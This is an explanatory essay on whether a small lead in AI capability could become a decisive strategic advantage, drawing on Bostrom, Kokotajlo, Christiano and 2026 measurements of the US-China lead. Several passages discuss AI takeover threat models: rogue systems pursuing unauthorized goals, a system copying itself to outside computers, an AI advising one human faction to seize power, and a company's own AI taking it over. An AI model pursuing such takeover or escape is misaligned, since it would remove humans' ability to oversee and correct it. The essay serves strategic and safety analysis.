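# Whether a small lead in AI capability can become a decisive strategic advantage

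## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and what has to be judged

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority over all others, in technology and anything else that matters, great enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what may happen once machines surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task. The term is now common in debates about artificial intelligence, mostly in discussions of races between the United States and China, between the companies that build the most capable models, and between AI systems that might one day act on their own behalf.

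The front-runner's lead in AI can be measured by how long a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present level. By that measure, the leads of 2026 look small. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead over China in frontier models (the most capable in existence) at two to three months. The question is whether a lead of that size could ever become control over everyone else.

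A world is multipolar if it has several actors or AI systems and none can dominate the others, and unipolar once one of them dominates the rest. Some people who worry about AI hope that a multipolar world would be safer. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, told a Stanford audience in 2007 that humans would probably be unable to monitor machines that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor each other, since each would have an interest in stopping any that broke their shared laws. (A reader transcribed his answer in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book.) This would not work if one system, slightly stronger than the others and pursuing goals that nobody authorized, could overpower them all before they joined forces.

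### What the holder could do and what it would do

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as any level of advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts this definition for its critique of AI races. Under this definition, an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 shows the difference. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's fifth chapter, the United States could have threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and carried it out if the threat failed, or it could have used the monopoly to build a US-led world government. The first course had advocates as different as the socialist philosopher Bertrand Russell and the game theory pioneer John von Neumann. The United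 States tried a mild form of the second in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have placed its nuclear weapons under an international agency. Stalin saw that the Western-aligned powers could outvote him, and the plan collapsed. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949.

The monopoly may not even have been decisive. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post thought that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its small stock of weapons while the enemy was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the bombers might not have got through, that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that the ruin of a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The dispute cannot be settled conclusively, because the United States never launched such an attack and there is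 no record of what it would have achieved. Anyone judging whether an AI lead would be decisive has the same difficulty, because they must judge it before the lead has been used.

Bostrom thought that the restraints on states in the 1940s might not apply to an AI system. States seldom stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Their leaders also have to fear factions on their own side, and a first strike would have killed many people and been very expensive. According to Dialogue Review's summary, an AI system may be indifferent to risk, has no factions to manage, and may find a way to disarm its rivals without bloodshed. These are conjectures about systems that did not exist when he wrote. The conjecture about factions looks the weakest, since a system that runs as thousands of copies could also have trouble coordinating.

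Some later writers include willingness in the definition. In the blog series *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing its own development. Under this definition, the same weapon can be decisive for one actor but not another. For example, a pathogen that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few might serve a terrorist group, but no democracy would consider using it.

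Bostrom's usage is still worth keeping because the leader's intentions can change, so rivals have to respond to what it could do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. They point out that the officials who make a promise leave office, and that the aims of those who stay may shift as dominance comes within reach. Their definition is stricter than Bostrom's because it requires the holder to be able to sustain its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, and note that an adversary might expect even a real advantage to be temporary. How long the dominance would last therefore has to be estimated separately.

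An AI system could cause a catastrophe with less than a decisive strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophe means serious damage on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. A system that wrecked civilization and was itself destroyed as a result would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. To rule, it would have to survive its own attack by keeping or rebuilding the power plants and factories it depends on.

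The lower bar matters most when several systems have similar strength. Suppose two of them could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its overall odds are best, even if those odds are slim. Sotala adds that a weaker system might not aim to control the world at all, and might only try to reach a position from which it could act freely and fend off stronger rivals. A rough balance among AI systems could therefore lower the chance of a decisive advantage but raise the chance of a failed attempt that kills millions of people.

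### Who leads, over whom, and by how much

A state starts with an army, a tax base and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons, while a company starts with none of these. In the 2014 discussion, readers considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. American capital spending on AI now runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Cipher Brief, and by the same estimate a project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold rise. Christiano's other objection depends less on the size of the budget. He argued that governments would be more likely to confiscate the assets of a firm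 that grew dominant by honest production than to be conquered by it.

Company and state may be hard to separate in practice. The government can buy what the company makes or build closer ties with it, and foreign governments may assume the two are close when they aren't. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A company could also turn its lead against its own government, though probably only in secret. Pimpale gives the example of an AI laboratory with a hidden drone swarm, which would be useful only until the state discovered it.

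An AI system acting for itself starts with even less, unless people give it resources or fight on its side. The reading group debated the precedent of Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Sceptics replied that Old World diseases did much of the killing and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, thought the rebels made the precedent more apt, because an AI might take over by advising one human faction in a war among several. The case also shows that a leader's prospects depend on whom it has to overcome. A leader that is ahead of its nearest rival may not be ahead of a coalition of all its rivals, and a rogue system would have to overcome humanity and any other AI systems that humanity could use in its defense. Whether these opponents stay united may matter as much as how strong they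 are.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt a common picture of the race in which AI advances through numbered levels of capability until some level N lets whoever reaches it dominate everyone at lower levels, even level N−1. They think progress may be continuous enough that no single step is decisive, and that the leader may need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. If they are right, a small lead has to become a large one before it gives a decisive strategic advantage.

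Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, suggests that this requirement may not always apply. If attack is easier than defense in some field, such as biological warfare, a relatively small edge in that field might be enough, whatever the system's general level of capability. The two positions are compatible, and which one describes a given lead depends on the offense-defense balance in the field, meaning how much an attacker must spend or know, relative to the defender, to succeed.

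### From a small lead to control

For a small lead in AI capability to become a decisive strategic advantage, it must last or grow, and the leader must convert it into power that rivals cannot match. To turn that advantage into control, the leader must use that power before rivals respond.

Each link can break in several ways. Rivals can copy a leader's methods, train their own systems on its model's outputs, or steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means safety from the best-resourced state attackers. Conversion can fail because a new weapon needs power, materials and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence, or because it does not work with the forces meant to use it. Rivals who see the advantage coming may also act before it arrives. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of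 Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of a "Superintelligence Strategy", predicts that they would threaten to sabotage the leader's data centers.

A lead can pass the first link and fail the second. Suppose that country A stays six months ahead of country B in AI, but A's armed forces need three years to buy, test and train with each new generation of systems, while B's need two. B then fields any given capability thirty months after A's laboratories first produced it, and A fields it after thirty-six, even though A has the better models. The figures are invented, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* uses the same reasoning to dismiss a lead of three to six months as militarily meaningless, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The argument works for weapons that an army must buy and learn to use, but it is weaker for a software attack,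 which could skip most of the delay.

The three links are not independent, because all of them may depend on how fast AI progresses. If each has an even chance of holding, multiplying gives a one-in-eight chance that all three hold, but the true chance could be higher or lower. An intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI, could widen the lead, yield stronger weapons and shorten the time rivals have to react. Theft of the leader's model would weaken more than one link, because it would narrow the lead and give a rival much of what it needs for defense.

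### The main camps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by how people expect advanced AI to change the distribution of power. Adherents of the dominance doctrine think each step from a lead in AI to a decisive advantage will happen, so the first actor to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, can easily neutralize its opponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) made this view influential in Washington, finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress becomes explosive.

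Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They expect humanity to lose control of the system, whoever builds it, so the advantage would belong to the AI. They therefore think it hardly matters which human competitor finishes first.

People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over the rest. On this view, a lead in AI capability can't be converted into a decisive strategic advantage, however long it lasts.

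Others expect it to break earlier because they think rivals will catch up. Unlike the replacement doctrine, this view is compatible with believing that AI will be immensely powerful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent strategic position, and argues that gains in computing efficiency help AI advantages spread quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean the same way, with more reservations. They also borrow the extinction camp's point that an intelligence explosion fast enough to open a decisive gap would raise the risk that no human actor remains in control of the result.

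Some prominent people fit into more than one of these camps. In their survey, Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, under all three doctrines. They quote him on how a temporary lead might become a durable advantage, list his estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of civilization-scale catastrophe (including from deliberate misuse), and cite his essay on a future in which AI speeds up science and does most jobs while the political and economic order survives.

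## How to measure a lead, and how large leads are now

The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China in 2026 at two to three months, which is one of the lowest estimates. Most others run from four to nine months. The estimates differ partly because the lead itself changes, since a strong release can narrow it overnight, but much of the spread comes from decisions about what to test and when to say a follower has caught up.

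### Units

People usually state a lead in months. A tester takes the follower's best model, finds an older model of the leader's that performs about as well, and counts the time between the two releases. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses this method. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was four months. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that Z.ai published its trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. Opus 4.6 is closed, so outsiders can use it only through an interface that Anthropic controls.

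The measured lead depends on what counts as performing "about as well" as the leader. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using this index, Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. That figure rests on a lenient rule. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

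Epoch also stated the gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A gap in points can be measured without deciding when a follower has caught up, but people are tempted to express it as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at "around 3 percent", and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a fall from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from other scales, but Epoch's index shows why they are hard to interpret. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on it, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. GPT-4 is therefore only 20 percent behind, despite three years of rapid progress between the two.

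Task length is an easier measure to picture. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that would take that person eight hours, so a long horizon doesn't mean the model is reliable. The estimates also come mostly from software tasks with a clear test of success, and a model may do worse at work that is harder to check.

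An actor's computing power indicates what it could build or run, whatever its current models can do. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. The gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in production because China buys, smuggles and rents American chips. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's cluster performance in GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. The 16-to-1 and 5-to-1 ratios are from different dates and count different things, and neither measures how well each country uses its chips.

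The narrowest measure of a lead is the difference in success rates on one kind of task. It is the most useful measure for judging a particular threat, but it is nearly useless for judging others. Success rates can rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that scores on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A gap of 50 percentage points on a test like that could be less than a year's progress.

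### Four months in other units

Epoch estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 to 15 index points a year, so a four-month lead equals about 5 points. Epoch's reported gap of 8 points would equal about six and a half months at that pace, which fits its stricter figure of six months better than its headline figure of four.

If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every *d* months, a developer with a lead of *t* months can handle tasks 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long as its follower can. The UK institute and Anthropic both roughly estimated in 2026 that this length doubles every four months, in which case a four-month lead means tasks twice as long. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which raises the ratio to about 2.6. On these estimates, when the follower's best model can handle four-hour tasks, the leader's would handle tasks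 of eight to ten hours.

An advantage in computing power can also be converted into months of lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and a four-month lead corresponds to about 2.3 times the computing power. The measured lead over China is about half of the 13 months, mainly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

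A roughly twofold difference in task length might matter a great deal if a crucial task lay between the two horizons, but very little otherwise. The conversions also assume a steady pace of progress. If progress became twice as fast, four months would correspond to about 10 index points, so a lead of the same number of months would be twice as large in capability.

### The gaps in 2026

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also measures leads by the time between the releases of comparable models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from April, about eight months behind. The table lists these results with the others.

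| Comparison | Tester and measure | Gap | Model or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed | AISI, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3, October 2026 |
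| Chinese behind American | CAISI, nine benchmarks | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 |
| Chinese behind American | CAISI, overall capability | About 6 months | GLM-5.2 |

The leading open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, so both comparisons describe much the same gap. That gap has not clearly grown or shrunk. Epoch's estimate of the general lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and has since risen to four. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and Epoch's October figure for cyber is at the upper end of that range.

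The newest figures show the United States ahead. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article estimates that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American companies make their models harder to copy. Part of the 18-point gap may reflect a recent revision of the index, which added tests that Chinese models did worse on.

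Public figures often quote numbers that suit their case. As 80,000 Hours notes, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and wants to sell more chips to China, has described China as "nanoseconds behind". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the gap at six to nine months, which is close to the measurements. Nobody has settled how many months would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer.

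Leads between individual developers are shorter. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of first place from February 2024 through June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A developer that loses first place after seven weeks was at most seven weeks ahead when it took the lead, at least in released models. The margins are also small. In late April 2026, OpenAI's best model was about 3 points ahead of Google's and Anthropic's best on Epoch's index, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. The uncertainty ranges of the three scores overlapped, so some changes of first place may be noise. All three companies are American, so a change of first place among them doesn't affect the US lead over China.

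This turnover makes it hard to see how any one company could convert its lead in released models into control, since seven weeks is very little time to build anything physical. The turnover is weaker evidence about unreleased models and about states, which could draw on all the companies in their territory.

### Where the measurements mislead

The software around a model can change its score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model. The lower score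 is the right one for comparing Astra with rivals tested on the standard harness, but the higher score better indicates what OpenAI could do with the model.

A test also stops measuring a lead once everyone does well on it. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the follower solves half the tasks, its odds are one to one, so the leader's are ten to one and the leader solves 91%. If the follower already solves 98%, the same lead takes the leader only to 99.8%. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on three high-school mathematics tests and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 97.4%, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1% respectively.

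Private tests also matter because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would put it no more than two months behind. But CAISI, using its own software test, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

An average can hide a large edge in one skill. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, prompting Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which based its verdict on rankings by the evaluator Arena. Kimi had come first in front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. If these ratings work like chess ratings, people would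 prefer Kimi's work over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. Kimi scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, reports its results on 41 exploit-writing tasks. Kimi never reached the most severe outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model at least four months behind overall and probably six. That is a reasonable summary of its general level, but the exploit-writing results are more useful for assessing the risk of an attack.

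### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of the figures in months measure the time between releases. If the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does, its real lead is longer by the difference. Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months to that because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, which outsiders have no good way to check.

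Epoch's index has the same limitation, because it gives no score to a model without enough public test results. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. This omission matters more for assessing a decisive advantage than for most other purposes. A company or state that meant to use its lead against others would have good reason to hide it, and a rogue system that emerged during internal testing could be ahead of every model outside the company.

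Even a released model can be more capable for its developer than for customers. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to find out the most the models could do. The public versions keep those safeguards on, but developers can remove them for their own use. A developer's lead over the public may therefore be larger than its lead over a rival developer.

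### Computing power to run the model

Rankings usually compare models on a limited budget per task, but what an actor can accomplish also depends on how many copies it can run and for how long. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. The horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. The study also found that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the larger budget added the equivalent of about ten months of progress.

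The same study estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. A follower that spent five times as much per task as the leader might more than close that gap, provided its model gained as much from the extra tokens. It might gain less. On one of AISI's simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled.

More computing power also allows more attempts at a task. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack in one of ten tries, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. If each of Kimi K3's tries has an independent 10% chance of success, nine tries give a 61% chance of at least one success, about the single-try success rate of one of the two best models. Repeated tries can be affordable, since AISI estimated the cost of a long run at $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2.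 But repetition helps only if the model is capable of the task and failures have little consequence, as in this simulation, which had no defenders to notice them.

Model rankings probably understate the American lead over China, because the United States has both better models and far more chips to run them on. Rankings overstate the position of a small group that downloads an open-weight model, because the group can run few copies, even though the model may be only six months behind the frontier. A rogue system that copied itself to outside computers could also run few copies at first, while its developer could run many more copies of the same model against it.

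## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as progress speeds up

If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a given number of months will mean a larger gap in capability, but the number of months may also grow or shrink. Which happens depends mostly on how soon the follower benefits from whatever made the leader faster.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI advanced without sudden jumps. His opponents expected advanced AI to arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, through steady growth across many firms and countries that traded with and copied one another. In that world the front-runner would always have rivals only slightly weaker, and it could hardly out-invent everyone else combined. Kokotajlo accepted that growth would be steady, and also Paul Christiano's guess that it would be 10 to 100 times as fast as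 in the Industrial Revolution. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

He pointed out that a leading project can use every idea that others publish, plus the ideas it keeps to itself. The project with the most private ideas therefore has more ideas to work with than any rival, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries in total.

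He then used history to estimate how large a lead would be enough. He claimed that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by about 1860, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else at once. No great power of the time conquered all the others, because none got 30 years ahead of them.

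Change that used to take 30 years would take three years if progress ran ten times as fast, and 0.3 years if it ran a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive, and noted that leads of that size are fairly common in technology. The American lead over China, at four to nine months on most estimates, falls within his range. But the low end assumes a hundredfold acceleration, and the world economy in 2026 is growing nowhere near that fast.

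The leader would also have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo thought it could, because leaks and spying depend on people working their way through organizations, and that would not speed up 10 to 100 times just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought lack of money would not force the leader to sell its discoveries, since DeepMind's parent company had covered the lab's losses for years.

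Readers disputed the history. One argued that the Germany of 1939 could not have fought for long in 1910, because suppliers then could not have produced enough fuel and steel for its army. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have seized western Europe's industry first and rebuilt its supply lines within a year or two. The same reader pointed out that the United States failed politically in Afghanistan, even though the enemy it faced in 2001 was armed mostly with weapons from a war that had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was not sure what it implied for AI. The objection about supplies applies quite directly to AI, since a leader in software depends on chips, power and factories that others may control.

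A further difficulty is that Kokotajlo drew his 30-year figure from large states, which start with a substantial share of the world's resources. A company starts with far less, so a lead that would be decisive for a great power might give the company little advantage.

### Ideas and clock time

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in his own argument that none of his critics had noticed. He had treated a lead as a stock of private ideas when arguing that it would last, but as a length of time when arguing that it would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. These are different quantities once progress speeds up.

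Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it needs a year to reach the leader's present level. If the whole field speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, it needs about five weeks. The leader is still 100 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk by 90%, even without any leaks or theft.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a highway, with one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time between them stays at three seconds. Projects that used only their own ideas would behave like this. He thought a leader would more realistically get perhaps 90% of its new ideas from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars forward. The leader then gains a little distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

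Kokotajlo's argument accounted for faster progress shortening the lead a project needs, but not for it also shortening the lead the project already has. If a field produces 100 ideas a year and a decisive lead is 30 years, that lead amounts to 3,000 ideas. After a tenfold speed-up, a decisive lead is only three years, but it is still 3,000 ideas. A project that was three years ahead before the speed-up has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, now equal to less than four months of progress. To dominate, it must find 2,700 more that its rivals don't get, just as it would have had to without the speed-up.

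One reader replied that power might depend on the lead in ideas. If the leader's private ideas include a way to blind an enemy's radar, that method works whether the enemy is a year or five weeks from discovering it. A shorter lead still matters because it gives the leader less time to use the method. Kokotajlo agreed that such a model might be better than his. He suggested checking whether the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but he had no data to test this.

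He kept part of his conclusion. He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely in an AI boom than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because leaks and spying would probably speed up less than research. He also thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of the boom would probably have a large enough lead to gain such an advantage. No company has clearly been in that position, although outsiders would find it hard to tell.

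### Why a country might manage it and a company might not

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But he did not think a company could do the same by keeping its discoveries to itself.

Christiano argued that a company has to pay for chips, electricity, data and other firms' technology. If it refuses to sell what it invents, it loses income, while competitors that sell their inventions can buy more of these inputs. The more valuable the invention, the more income the company loses by hiding it. Kokotajlo replied that investors could support a secretive project for a few years, and that a government could do so for longer by taxing the whole AI industry, so the project's budget would grow with the industry. Christiano also argued that if computing power came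 to dominate the economy, a project that owned more of it than everyone else combined would have to be about as large as a coalition of states.

Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with their closed models, so a company in 2026 doesn't have to choose between income and secrecy. Still, Kokotajlo doubted that any company could take over the world by selling products, since rivals would copy them or a government would step in, as Christiano had argued in 2014. Kokotajlo thought a company was more likely to gain control of its government from the inside, through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and that the company's own AI systems would probably have taken it over first.

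Christiano's distinction looks right on the evidence so far. A state can draw on all the developers in its territory, fund research that earns nothing and restrict what rivals can buy. Companies that have taken first place have usually lost it within weeks.

### What a fixed lag is worth

The leader's relative strength depends on more than how many private ideas it has or how many months it is ahead. A hundred private ideas matter more to a project that knows a thousand others than to one that knows a million. Suppose capability can be measured on a scale where twice the number means twice the strength, and the follower reaches every level *L* months after the leader. The ratio of the leader's strength to the follower's then depends on the shape of the growth curve.

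*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths that progress can take, depending on an elasticity. This is the percentage by which new improvements to algorithms speed up when existing algorithms get 1% better, with human labor and other outside inputs held fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, the growth rate falls over time and progress fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

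Under exponential growth, the formula that converts a lead into task length also applies to strength. If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as strong as its rival. This ratio doesn't depend on the date, so it stays constant. A leader that is twice as strong today will still be twice as strong in ten years, although the absolute difference will be much larger.

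The simplest case of self-sustaining acceleration has an elasticity of 2, which means doubling capability quadruples the speed of improvement. Capability then follows a hyperbola that climbs toward infinity at a fixed date, and it is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time left until that date. The follower is where the leader was *L* months ago, when the time left was *t* + *L*, so its capability is proportional to 1/(*t* + *L*). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore (*t* + *L*)/*t*, or 1 + *L*/*t*. The table compares the two kinds of growth for a lag of four months.

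| Time left on the leader's curve | Leader's strength relative to follower, hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.33 | 2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 5 | 2 |
| 1 week | About 18 | 2 |

When the percentage growth rate of capability falls, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's shrinks instead. If capability grew in a straight line from zero, then after one year a leader would be 1.5 times as capable as a follower four months behind (12 divided by 8), but after four years only 1.09 times as capable (48 divided by 44).

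A small lead could therefore become a large one even if the leader does nothing to extend it. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that relatively small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power, but they present this as a possible consequence, and their model doesn't include competitors.

On a hyperbolic curve, a follower keeps up only if its lag shrinks in proportion to the time left before the curve becomes vertical. With a year left, a leader four months ahead is 1.33 times as capable as the follower. To hold that ratio with one month left, the follower would have to be only ten days behind. If copying an advance still takes months at that stage, because people have to change jobs or spies have to get access, the leader will pull away.

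### Why the curve would flatten

No real system can reach infinite capability, so growth would have to slow before the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. How early it slows is important, and could depend on when data or computing power runs short, or human researchers if AI can do only part of their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while experiments used the rest. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for its test runs to finish. More chips would help, but making and running them takes factories, raw materials and power plants.

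AI could also produce a burst of progress that soon stops if it helps with some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would fall only by half. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. Chip software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as fast.

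*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents that optimize algorithms to robots that pick apples. The robots quickly pick the low fruit, but people may still have to pick the higher fruit. If so, progress would look faster in the first months of automated research than it would later, and extending the early trend would overestimate the leader's future gains.

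A ceiling also limits how long the leader's advantage lasts. Suppose the curve goes flat for everyone at the level the leader reaches with one month left. At that moment the leader is five times as strong as a follower four months behind. The leader then stops improving while the follower continues, so the ratio falls to 4 after one month, 3 after two, 2 after three and 1 after four. The leader would therefore have four months, the length of the original lag, to turn its advantage into permanent control.

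The outcome is different if each side's ceiling depends on its own chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that many improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms do nothing for a developer until it has enough computing power to use them. A follower with fewer chips would then remain at a lower level, even if it knew everything the leader knew. The American advantage in computing power may therefore sustain a lead longer than any secret methods could.

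### How advances reach rivals

Publication is the quickest way for an advance to spread and the easiest for the leader to stop. A rival that reads a paper or downloads a model's parameters only has to put the method to work, not discover it. Even from a release without technical details, rivals learn that the new ability is possible and worth pursuing.

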